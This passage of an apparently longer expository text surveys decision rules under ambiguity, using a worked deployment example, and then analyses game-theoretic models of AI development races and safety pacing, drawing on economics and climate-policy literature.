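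Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted form, which counts the best prior as well:

V = α × (worst expected utility) + (1 − α) × (best expected utility)

If α is 1, this rule is maxmin. In the example, deploying is worth 0.59 − 0.9975α, so the actor should deploy if α is below about 0.59. With equal weights (α = 0.5), deploying is again worth 0.09. Evidence about the technology cannot determine α, because α describes the actor's attitude to knowing no more than the range.

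### Counting every prior

Maxmin takes no account of any prior except the worst one. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005, in which the actor gives each prior a weight μ and passes its expected utility through a concave function φ before averaging:

V = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u]) )

If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. The more φ curves, the more a bad prior reduces the total. Suppose the actor considers 5% and 30% equally likely values of π, and uses φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a measures its aversion to ambiguity. Deploying is worth 0.09 if a is 0, 0.03 if a is 0.5 and −0.03 if a is 1. The actor should refuse to deploy once a exceeds about 0.75. As a grows without limit, the value approaches the maxmin result of −0.41. Van der Ploeg (2017) notes the same limit for climate policy and says the result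 no longer depends on the prior probabilities, which he thinks is why people like maxmin.

The actor must also decide which of its uncertainties to treat as ambiguity. In the original example, the high-risk kind has a firm 10% chance. If the actor treats that as an ordinary chance, deploying is worth 0.39 whatever the value of a. If it treats the two kinds as rival models and sets a to 0.5, deploying is worth −0.19. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have to make this choice. For other actors, the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is often too loose to settle it.

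Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a different method, robust control, from engineering. The actor has a best guess P but fears that it is wrong, so it imagines an opponent who can replace P with another model Q at a price:

V = min over Q of { E_Q[u] + κ × R(Q, P) }

R is the relative entropy, which is zero if the two models are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart with data. The number κ sets how heavily moving away from the best guess is penalized. Suppose the best guess is 10% and κ is 4. The worst case is a 23% chance of the high-risk kind. Deploying is worth −0.13 at that chance, but the penalty adds 0.29, so the total is 0.16 and the actor deploys. If κ is 2, the worst case is 45% and the total is −0.19, so the actor refuses. The smooth model gives the same result when a is 0.5, because the two formulas are identical when φ is exponential and κ equals 1/a.

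In robust control, the actor starts with a best guess and considers every model, but takes models less seriously the further they are from that guess. The actor therefore doesn't need a list of admissible priors. However, an actor with no idea of the risk may lack the best guess that the method requires.

### Minimising regret

Regret is how much better the actor could have done with the best option. Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest worst regret in 1951, and Charles Manski later used the rule to choose treatments from limited data:

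choose the option that minimises: max over P in C of { best expected utility under P − the option's expected utility under P }

If the actor deploys, its largest regret is 0.41, because refusing would have been that much better at 30%. If it refuses, its largest regret is 0.59, because deploying would have been that much better at 5%. To keep its largest regret as small as possible, it should therefore deploy. If it can choose at random, it can reduce its largest regret to 0.24 by deploying with 59% probability.

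| Rule | What the actor supplies | Result for deploying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A 10% chance of the high-risk kind | 0.39 | Deploy |
| Maxmin | The range 5% to 30% | −0.41 | Refuse |
| Weighted | The same range, and α = 0.5 | 0.09 | Deploy |
| Smooth ambiguity | Equal weights on 5% and 30%, and a = 1 | −0.03 | Refuse |
| Robust control | A best guess of 10%, and κ = 2 | −0.19 | Refuse |
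| Minimax regret | The range 5% to 30% | Largest regret 0.41, against 0.59 for refusing | Deploy |

The result of minimax regret depends on what the actor counts as a scenario. The calculation above measures regret under each prior. If the actor instead measures it for each kind of technology, deploying the high-risk kind brings a regret of 3.2 and refusing the low-risk kind brings a regret of 0.79, so the actor should refuse.

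An option the actor rejects can also change the result. Suppose the actor could spend 0.3 on a detector instead of deploying, and the detector is worth 2 if the technology is high-risk and nothing otherwise. The detector's expected value is −0.2 at 5% and 0.3 at 30%, so its largest regret is 0.79. But because it is the best option at 30%, it raises the largest regret of deploying from 0.41 to 0.71. The largest regret of refusing is still 0.59, so refusing is now the best choice. Many theorists think that adding an option nobody picks should never reverse a choice between the others.

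### A regret calculation for AI safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret for a regulator who must set how an AI laboratory divides its computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. The paper is a preprint, and its main risk figures come from judgments by one group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to go from automating programming to building AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control of it. Half of its computing power goes to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

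The regulator chooses fixed shares of computing power for the whole period. It must keep the loss of service to customers within a set limit and delay no milestone by more than 12 months. It considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In some, the research is less productive than expected or carries over poorly to stronger models. In others, danger continues after the 18 months, or safety work also makes AI more capable, which Gan calls a spillover. For each possibility, regret is the difference between the chance of catastrophe under the fixed shares and the lowest chance the regulator could have achieved if it had known the truth. Gan compares 11,804 ways of dividing the computing power.

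In one main case, customers can give up 11.5% of the service they would receive during the 18 months, and can later use all the computing power that capability research frees. The best fixed rule raises the safety share to 14.5% by taking from customers and nothing from capability research. This lowers the risk from 75% to 58% if safety research works as expected. In the ten possibilities without a spillover, the rule's regret is zero to two decimal places. With a spillover, its regret reaches 5.9 percentage points, when the rule leaves a 36.2% risk and an informed regulator could have achieved 30.3%.

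Whether safety work also makes AI more capable matters more than how well safety research works, because this spillover changes which rules are feasible. If the spillover exists, taking computing power for safety delays the laboratory less and harms customers less, so an informed regulator would choose more safety. If safety research works better or worse than expected, the same rules remain feasible and roughly the same one is best. Finding out whether there is a spillover would reduce the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

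A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the same rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe but has almost no regret, because no affordable fixed rule does better. Gan also warns that measuring regret in percentage points understates differences between risks near 100%. Reducing a risk from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of survival but counts as only one point. Gan tests the rule only against the 13 possibilities and holds the underlying hazard of AI fixed across them, so the small regrets do not show that a regulator can ignore other unknowns.

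### Does aversion to ambiguity lead to more precaution?

The maxmin actor refuses a technology that an actor with a 10% belief would deploy, but results from the economics of insurance are more mixed on whether ambiguity aversion favours caution. Economists distinguish self-insurance, which is spending that reduces the size of a loss (such as on sprinklers), from self-protection, which is spending that reduces its probability (such as on safer wiring).

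Alary and colleagues use the smooth model to show that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance but can lower self-protection. An ambiguity-averse person behaves like someone with a more pessimistic belief p̂ about the chance of loss. Suppose a measure lowers that chance by the same small amount in every scenario, and the person pays for it whether or not the loss happens. With two outcomes, the most they would pay per unit of probability removed is

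(u(good) − u(bad)) / (p̂ × u′(bad) + (1 − p̂) × u′(good))

where u′ is the value of a little extra money in each outcome. Pessimism leaves the benefit in the numerator unchanged. But it raises the expected cost in the denominator, because the person now thinks it more likely that they will be poor and will miss the money they spent. For example, someone with log utility has 100 and would be left with 20 after an accident. At a believed risk of 10%, they would pay about 1.15 to remove one percentage point of it. At 20%, they would pay only 0.89.

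This effect depends on the victim surviving and still having a use for money. If extra money is worth nothing after the loss, u′(bad) is zero and the effect reverses: raising p̂ from 10% to 20% raises the payment by an eighth. The result of Alary and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, though it fits a company that would survive in reduced form.

In *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, Snow (2011) reached the opposite conclusion about self-protection. According to Alary and colleagues, he assumed that effort cuts the probability of loss by the same proportion in every scenario. A measure that halves the risk removes ten percentage points from a 20% risk but only half a point from a 1% risk. Because self-protection then helps most in the scenarios that an ambiguity-averse person fears most, such a person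 wants more of it.

The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people protect themselves. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) considers people who act before the danger arrives, like someone who exercises when young to avoid a heart attack when old. The earlier expense or effort cannot make a later loss harder to bear. In this model, ambiguity aversion raises self-protection if the effort doesn't make the probabilities more uncertain and the person's aversion to ambiguity weakens as they become better off. If that aversion does not vary with how well off they are, it doesn't change what they would pay for a small reduction in the risk. Safety research before deployment resembles Berger's case more than it resembles a premium due at the moment of the accident.

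In the deployment example, suppose a safeguard halves the chance of catastrophe for both kinds of technology. An actor with a 10% belief would pay up to 0.30 for it. A maxmin actor that had to deploy would pay up to 0.70. But if the maxmin actor could refuse to deploy, it would pay no more than the actor with the 10% belief, because refusing guarantees 0 and deploying with the safeguard guarantees only about 0.30 before subtracting the safeguard's price.

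An untested safeguard can also add ambiguity. Alary and colleagues show that if effort to prevent a loss spreads out the possible probabilities of that loss, ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection further. Insurance also adds ambiguity if customers don't know how likely the insurer is to pay, and *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds that ambiguity aversion then lowers demand for cover.

### Ambiguity in models of climate catastrophe

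*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) studies tipping points, thresholds beyond which the climate system changes abruptly. In its main simulations, the possibility of a tipping point by itself raises the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Aversion to ambiguity about where the threshold lies can strengthen or weaken the tipping point's effect in theory, and it raises the tax in the paper's numerical model. An earlier version, *Tipping points and ambiguity in IAMs*, reports that the possibility of tipping affects the cost of carbon more than ambiguity about the threshold does.

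Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, explain that ambiguity aversion changes how much society values lowering the chance of tipping and how much it values a policy's different effects before and after tipping. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, separate how strongly a planner dislikes uncertainty about models from how much the models disagree. They use experts' judgments about climate catastrophes to estimate how much each contributes to the best level of emission cuts.

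Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, find that planners whose aversion to ambiguity falls as they become better off generally invest more in the future. But the nonlinear relation between warming and welfare can change the size of this effect or even reverse it. The source of the ambiguity also matters. In the model in KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or economic damage leads to larger emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of those cuts leads to smaller ones. An actor that dislikes ambiguity should therefore compare the ambiguity about the danger with the ambiguity about the precaution.

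### The objection that the set decides everything

Bayesians, who hold that a rational actor should have a single prior and update it by Bayes' rule, object that these rules still require an arbitrary choice, now of a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the deployment example, a maxmin actor deploys if the highest admissible chance of the high-risk kind is 19% and refuses if it is 21%, no matter how strongly the evidence favors lower values. One adviser with a high estimate can therefore determine the decision. Minimax regret also depends on the top of the range. With the bottom at 5%, the actor should deploy if the top is below about 35% and refuse if it is higher.

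A defender can reply that a single prior has the same problem. An expected utility maximiser also switches from deploying to refusing when its belief passes 19.8%, and may have no better reason for believing 15% than 25%. A range at least makes this uncertainty visible to readers. Robust control and the smooth model also let the actor give less weight to far-fetched priors instead of fully including or excluding them. This makes the choice less abrupt, although the actor still has to pick the weights or the penalty.

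Bayesians also object that a maxmin actor seems to hold contradictory beliefs. It refuses to deploy because the chance of the high-risk kind may be 30%, and it refuses to buy the detector because the chance may be only 5%. No single belief makes both refusals best. At 15% or below, the actor should deploy rather than refuse, and above 15%, it should buy the detector rather than refuse. Defenders of maxmin accept this, since Ellsberg's choices have the same pattern. The actor wants a choice it can justify under every admissible prior, and refusing is the only one that never has a negative expected value.

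### Learning with a set of priors

An actor can revise a set of priors by applying Bayes' rule to each one. Evidence often narrows the set. After ten safe rounds, for example, the range of 5% to 30% shrinks to 0.6% to 4.8%. A maxmin actor would deploy after only three safe rounds, but it would refuse to run those rounds itself, so it needs evidence from elsewhere.

A good test can be worth more to a maxmin actor than to an expected utility maximiser. The test that flags 70% of high-risk technologies and 10% of low-risk ones is worth 0.15 to an expected utility maximiser who thinks the technology has a 10% chance of being high-risk. If the test raises no flag, a maxmin actor whose range for that chance was 5% to 30% lowers it to 1.7% to 12.5% and deploys. Deploying only if there is no flag has an expected value of at least 0.21 under every prior in the original range. Without the test, this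 actor would refuse to deploy and get 0, so the test is worth 0.21.

But evidence can also widen the set. Suppose the actor is sure that the high-risk kind has a 10% chance, so it is ready to deploy at a value of 0.39. It then gets a free report that is positive for half of all technologies, but it has no idea whether a positive report is good or bad news. After a positive report, the chance of the high-risk kind could be anywhere from 0%, if no high-risk technology gets a positive report, to 20%, if they all do. A negative report leaves the same range. Since 20% is just above the break-even point, the maxmin actor refuses to deploy whichever report it gets.

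Before the actor reads the report, its best plan is to deploy regardless of what the report shows. After reading it, the actor abandons that plan. If it foresees this, it would give up as much as 0.39 to avoid seeing the report. I. J. Good's proof implies that a lone expected utility maximiser would never give up anything to avoid free evidence, and many Bayesians regard this as the strongest argument for a single prior.

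One reply is to commit to the original plan. A regulator could announce in advance which test results would stop a deployment, and follow that plan even if its revised set of priors made another choice look safer. This preserves the gains but requires the regulator to act against its later judgment. Another reply is to update differently, for example by discarding priors that made the evidence unlikely. That would not help here, because every prior gave the report the same 50% chance of being positive.

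In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the set of priors the actor may start with. Their condition, rectangularity, requires the set to include every combination of a belief about which evidence will arrive with beliefs about what would follow from each piece of evidence. In the example, the chance of the high-risk kind could be 20% after a positive report and also 20% after a negative one. The set must therefore include a prior that combines these two beliefs and puts the chance at 20% from the start. The actor's initial belief becomes a range of 0% to 20%. The actor refuses both before and after reading the report, so it has no plan to abandon and no reason to avoid the report.

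This consistency requires the actor to include priors it may have good evidence against, such as priors that contradict the 10% it was sure of. In Ellsberg's urn with three colours, suppose the player will learn whether the ball is yellow before learning its exact colour. A rectangular set then includes priors that give red only a one-in-nine chance, although the player knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Schneider answer that the set represents how the actor makes decisions, and can be larger than the set of probabilities it considers possible. The set also depends on the order in which evidence will arrive, so two regulators who know the same facts but have scheduled different tests may need different sets of priors.

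## How does uncertainty about a shared catastrophe change a race?

In the deployment example, an actor that refuses to deploy is safe, but in a race a rival may deploy the same technology anyway, and any resulting catastrophe would hit both. Refusing lowers the risk only if the actor is pivotal, meaning its choice changes the probability of catastrophe given what the others do.

### A game between two states

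*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into safety. One state is certain to build AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B.

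If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the shared risk of catastrophe. A state's expected payoffs are:

| This state's pace | The other state keeps to the baseline | The other state accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
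| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

When the other state accelerates, this state pays c whatever it does. Accelerating is then always better, by (0.5 − x)(A − B). When the other state keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings the same gain but also creates the cost. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Each state then accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the states are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither state gains by accelerating alone, but mutual acceleration is stable too.

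If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain from accelerating is 2, and two states at the baseline expect 6 each. If c is 1, a state that accelerates alone expects 7, so restraint fails and both end up with 5. If c is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, and restraint can hold. But even if c is 100, a state whose rival is accelerating gets −94 by accelerating and −96 by holding back. Greater danger makes an agreement possible but doesn't rule out a race, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize ways for each state to verify what the other is doing.

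Another version of the model has many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and both states earn interim returns until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and if steady development brings higher interim returns than accelerating. States can also threaten to accelerate permanently after a breach, but the threat works only if they can detect breaches. When AGI is likely to arrive soon, the interim returns matter little and the game is close to the one-off version.

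### Replacing a known risk with a belief

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states know the cost, c, and agree on it. Suppose instead that c is the risk of catastrophe multiplied by a loss of 100, and that accelerating carries the same unknown risk as in the deployment example, either 1% or 20% with a mean of 2.9%. Each state chooses only once, so the mean can replace the known risk. The expected cost is then 2.9, which is above 2, so the states are in a coordination game. If they trust each other, both keep to the baseline and each expects a payoff of 6.

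Suppose that a free public test reveals the true risk before the two states choose. With 90% probability the risk is 1%, so c is 1, both states accelerate and each gets 5. With 10% probability the risk is 20%, and both can still show restraint and get 6 each. Each state's expected payoff falls from 6 to 5.1. I. J. Good's proof that free evidence cannot hurt applies only to a lone actor. Here the test hurts both states because their shared ignorance had been keeping them at the baseline.

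The test can also help. If the states initially assigned only a 2% probability to the higher risk, the expected loss would be 1.38, and without a test both would accelerate and expect a payoff of 4.62. With the test, they would expect 5.02, because they would hold back if the risk turned out to be high. Whether rivals benefit from learning the risk depends on which game they would play without that information.

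### Four outcomes when one state is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, allow one state to have a lead. They build on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which competitors give up safety for speed. Two states are pursuing superintelligence. Each either pauses, which removes the risk from its own project, or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be much larger than that. Four combinations of choices can be stable:

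| Outcome | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The loss is so large that neither state gains by racing |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than the catastrophe, especially when they are level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

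Trust is the coordination game from the RAND report. Safe Harmony has no counterpart there, because a state in the RAND game never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses may still win, and if it does, it wins safely, so its restraint lowers the risk even if the laggard races.

The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. A mean can't be calculated from these shares, because they only show how many people put the risk above a certain level. The uncertainty in the model is instead about how much capability superintelligence requires. More of this uncertainty makes pausing rational in a wider range of cases, because neither state can be confident that racing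 would bring victory.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people see the loss as increasingly severe. They cite open letters by researchers and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In their model, however, it is governments' view of the loss that matters, and polls are only indirect evidence of that view.

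### When the shared loss cancels out

A larger loss favours restraint in both of these models. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for the final stage of a race. Two states are close to deploying AGI, which is worth V if it is safe. The first to deploy pays a cost I. The technology is safe with probability π, in which case the second state receives a share S of the value. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

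first to deploy = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines. It therefore drops out when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival do so, and the state prefers to go first once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state that compared deploying with a world in which nobody deploys would wait for a much higher value, (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π). Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because a state in that gap deploys even though its own expected payoff is negative.

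This example assumes the technology is safe with 80% probability, deploying costs 10, and the winner takes everything. The last column gives the threshold for a planner who adds up both states' losses.

| Loss to each state | Value at which a state deploys to get ahead | Value at which deploying pays for the state itself | Value at which deploying pays for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
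| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If the technology is worth 30 and the loss is 100, the first state to deploy expects a payoff of −6 and the second expects −20. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change the first threshold, but it makes the suicide region ten times as wide.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state avoids the war by refraining from a first strike, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. Refraining from deploying AGI does not protect a state in this way if its rival deploys.

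Tan predicts that, contrary to what many people expect, a limited AI disaster would not make rivals more cautious unless it led governments to change the payoffs. A higher estimate of D has no effect on the first threshold. This prediction assumes that a disaster would change only estimates of the size of the loss, but it might also show that the technology is less likely to be safe. If π fell from 80% to 50% in the example, the first threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, because the prize would be less certain. The second would rise more, from 37.5 to 120, so the states would still deploy too early.

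The cancellation is exact only if the technology is equally safe in either state's hands. A state that thinks its own version is safer has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D times the difference between the two chances of success. If it puts its own chance at 85% and its rival's at 75%, and D is 100, this "saviour premium" is 10. That is enough to offset the whole cost of deploying, and a larger loss would make the state still more eager. If both rivals think their own version is safer, at least one of them is wrong. By the same formula, a state that thinks its rival's version is safer has a reason to let the rival go first.

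Tan proposes to change the payoffs directly. In the example, either of two changes would raise the first threshold to the planner's 62.5: a penalty of 200 that falls only on a state whose technology proves unsafe, or a guarantee that the second state gets 40% of the value. Tan wants states to post the penalty in advance, but concedes that no state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Sharing the value has no such limit, and with equal shares neither state would gain anything by going first.

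### When a leader's restraint lowers the risk

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur at some hazard rate. This rate stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

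Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far beyond the safety threshold slows or pauses until its rival catches up, and then both advance at speed g, the fastest speed that carries no risk. Pacing doesn't require altruism, because each firm wants to keep its own future profits.

Which plan is an equilibrium depends on the hazard and on what a firm gives up by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g) × α. If the hazard is constant, these two amounts are the cutoffs that determine which plan is an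 equilibrium. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 0.18 and β is 0.08, the cutoffs are 5% and 9% a year.

| Hazard rate while ahead of safety | Plans that are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing |
| 5% to 9% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 9% | Pacing |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the safety threshold faces a rival that always races. The leader does slightly better by racing, which gives it 0.3448 for each unit of current profit, than by slowing until the rival catches up, which gives it 0.3396.

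Above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down even if its rival never will. The follower's weaker technology is still within the safety threshold, so the leader can remove all the risk for a while by staying within it too. But if two firms are tied and one slows down, the other becomes the leader. Racing still fails as an equilibrium because an equilibrium plan must be the best choice in every position the firms could reach, including those where one is ahead.

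Even when the hazard is high, a leader that is already far beyond safety races on under the pacing plan, because by waiting it would give up a great deal of growth while the danger continued. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys, with a fixed lag. In the illustration, which uses a discount rate of 15%, a known hazard of 6% sustains pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 2.7 years, and a hazard of 7% only if it is shorter than about 6.4 years. At 9% or more, pacing is possible with any lag. But when progress is hidden, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, by a weaker test that ignores positions the firms never reach. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who report on firms' internal models.

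### Who is pivotal?

Tan and the RAND report reach different conclusions about deterrence even though their payoffs are similar. In Tan's example, with a value of 30 and a loss of 100, a state expects −6 if it deploys and −20 if its rival does. If neither deploys, both get 0, so a state that was confident of its rival's restraint would have no reason to deploy, despite the value of being first. Mutual restraint is therefore stable in the suicide region, as it is in the coordination game. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead by default. The result that danger does not deter depends on that assumption as much as on the cancellation.

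| Model | Risk if one actor holds back and the other does not | Effect of a greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Unchanged | Mutual restraint becomes stable, but so is mutual acceleration |
| Tan | Unchanged, and the rival is expected to go ahead | None on when states deploy |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower, as long as the actor holding back is the leader | Racing stops being an equilibrium |

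Suppose, in the deployment example, that a rival is certain to deploy the same technology and that a second deployment adds no risk. If the technology is low-risk, the actor expects 0.79 from deploying and −0.20 from refusing. If it is high-risk, the actor expects −3.2 from deploying and −4.0 from refusing. Deploying is better in both cases, so nothing the actor could learn about the risk would change its choice. The value of knowing for certain whether the technology is low-risk or high-risk therefore falls from 0.32 to zero.

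Between these extremes, the actor may assign some probability to its rival deploying. The illustrative figures below again assume that a second deployment adds no risk.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the actor refuses | Actor's risk cutoff | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

An actor that thinks its rival is 80% likely to deploy should therefore accept more than four times the risk it would accept alone, and has no use for research into which kind of technology it has. Society as a whole may still badly need that research, for instance to persuade both actors to stop.

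The assumption that a second deployment adds no risk is also doubtful, because two AI systems built by different teams could fail in different ways. If each deployment carried an independent chance of catastrophe, the actor's cutoff would return to 4.8% even with a rival certain to deploy, and perfect information would be worth 0.26. The fact that a rival will deploy anyway is a good reason to go ahead only if the rival's technology would cause the same catastrophes as the actor's own.

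Which model fits a real race depends on facts from outside the models, such as whether one developer has a clear lead. A leader whose rivals are well behind can lower the risk by waiting, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a developer level with several others usually cannot. Tan points out that the cancellation also holds for any number of players, and the more players there are, the less likely any one of them is to be pivotal.

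### An unknown hazard in a lasting race

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard they face. In the one-off RAND game, each state could treat its mean risk as if it were known. A race that continues for years repeatedly exposes firms to the same unknown hazard, so the mean overstates how much that hazard affects a firm's plans.

Fudenberg and Koh convert any pattern of danger into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing forever from the safety threshold exactly as valuable:

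effective hazard = 1 / (value of racing) − (net discount rate)

The value of racing is measured per unit of current profit. The net discount rate is the firm's discount rate minus the growth rate of its profits while both firms race. In the illustration above, with a discount rate of 15%, the net rate is 0.15 − (0.18 − 0.08) = 0.05. A firm that faces a known, constant hazard h values racing at 1/(0.05 + h).

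Suppose both firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 19% a year, an average of 10%. Racing is worth 16.7 in the first case and 4.2 in the second, or 10.4 on average. The effective hazard is therefore 1/10.4 − 0.05, or about 4.6%, less than half the average. If the hazard were known to be 10%, racing would not be an equilibrium, because 10% is above the upper cutoff of 9%. Under uncertainty, the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff of 5%, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

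This calculation, which is not in Fudenberg and Koh's paper, assumes that both firms race forever and never respond to what they learn. In reality, they would revise their beliefs. After ten years of racing without a disaster, the belief in the higher hazard would fall from 50% to 14% and the average hazard from 10% to 3.6%, which would encourage them to keep going. A full analysis would have to work out each firm's best plan at every belief, but it isn't needed to show that permanent pacing would still break down. A firm can always choose to race forever, which is worth 10.4 on average whatever its rival does, while permanent pacing is worth only 10.

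Uncertainty also changes the effect of patience. Fudenberg and Koh show that a lower discount rate favours pacing if the hazard grows as firms move further beyond safety, and makes no difference if the hazard is constant and known. If the hazard is constant but unknown, patience favours racing, because a patient firm gives more weight to the distant future, which it is likely to reach only if the hazard is low. In the example, the effective hazard at a net discount rate of 50% would be almost 9%, close to the average. The race is no safer for patient firms, because firms that race forever at any constant hazard are certain to have a disaster eventually.

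### When waiting makes the technology safer

Rivals may also use a delay to make their technology safer, without learning anything about the size of the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, studies two states that can do this. It cites the physicists working on the atomic bomb who, in 1942, considered whether a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculation behind the idea was flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The United States had gone ahead partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building a bomb too.

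In each period of the model, a state can deploy its technology or wait. Each period also brings a chance of moving up to the next of three levels of knowledge. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the top level, deployment carries no risk of disaster. Winning is worth 0, a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

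In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, a weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and one state is ahead. What the states do in the least dangerous equilibrium depends on the risk from the most powerful version:

| Risk from the most powerful version | What the leader and the laggard do | What they do if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy it | Both deploy it |
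| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits | Both deploy it |
| Above about 20% | Both wait | Both deploy a weaker version |

A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 19% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would deploy versions they had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Further improvements help once the states are already using their most powerful versions whatever happens.

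The states in this model know the risks exactly. If they did not, they would act on their beliefs about the risk, but the chance of a disaster would still depend on the actual risk. Suppose a new technique convinced both states that the risk had fallen from 21% to 16% when it had not changed. They would stop waiting and face the full 21%, so overestimating a safety technique in a race could be worse than never having had it.

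*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a race can become more or less dangerous when a state that has fallen behind catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard does not deploy a risky version until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys an unsafe version while still behind because it has little other chance of winning. The risk then falls when it catches up and can compete more safely. Greater enmity never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues analyze only the least dangerous equilibrium, and rivals who fail to coordinate on it could do considerably worse.

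### Not knowing where the danger begins

Some catastrophes happen only if the actors together cross a threshold, such as a climate tipping point. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used an experiment to compare uncertainty about how bad it would be to cross the threshold with uncertainty about where the threshold lies. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players in experiments of this type can spend their own money on imaginary emission cuts. If the group cuts too little, everyone suffers a large loss.

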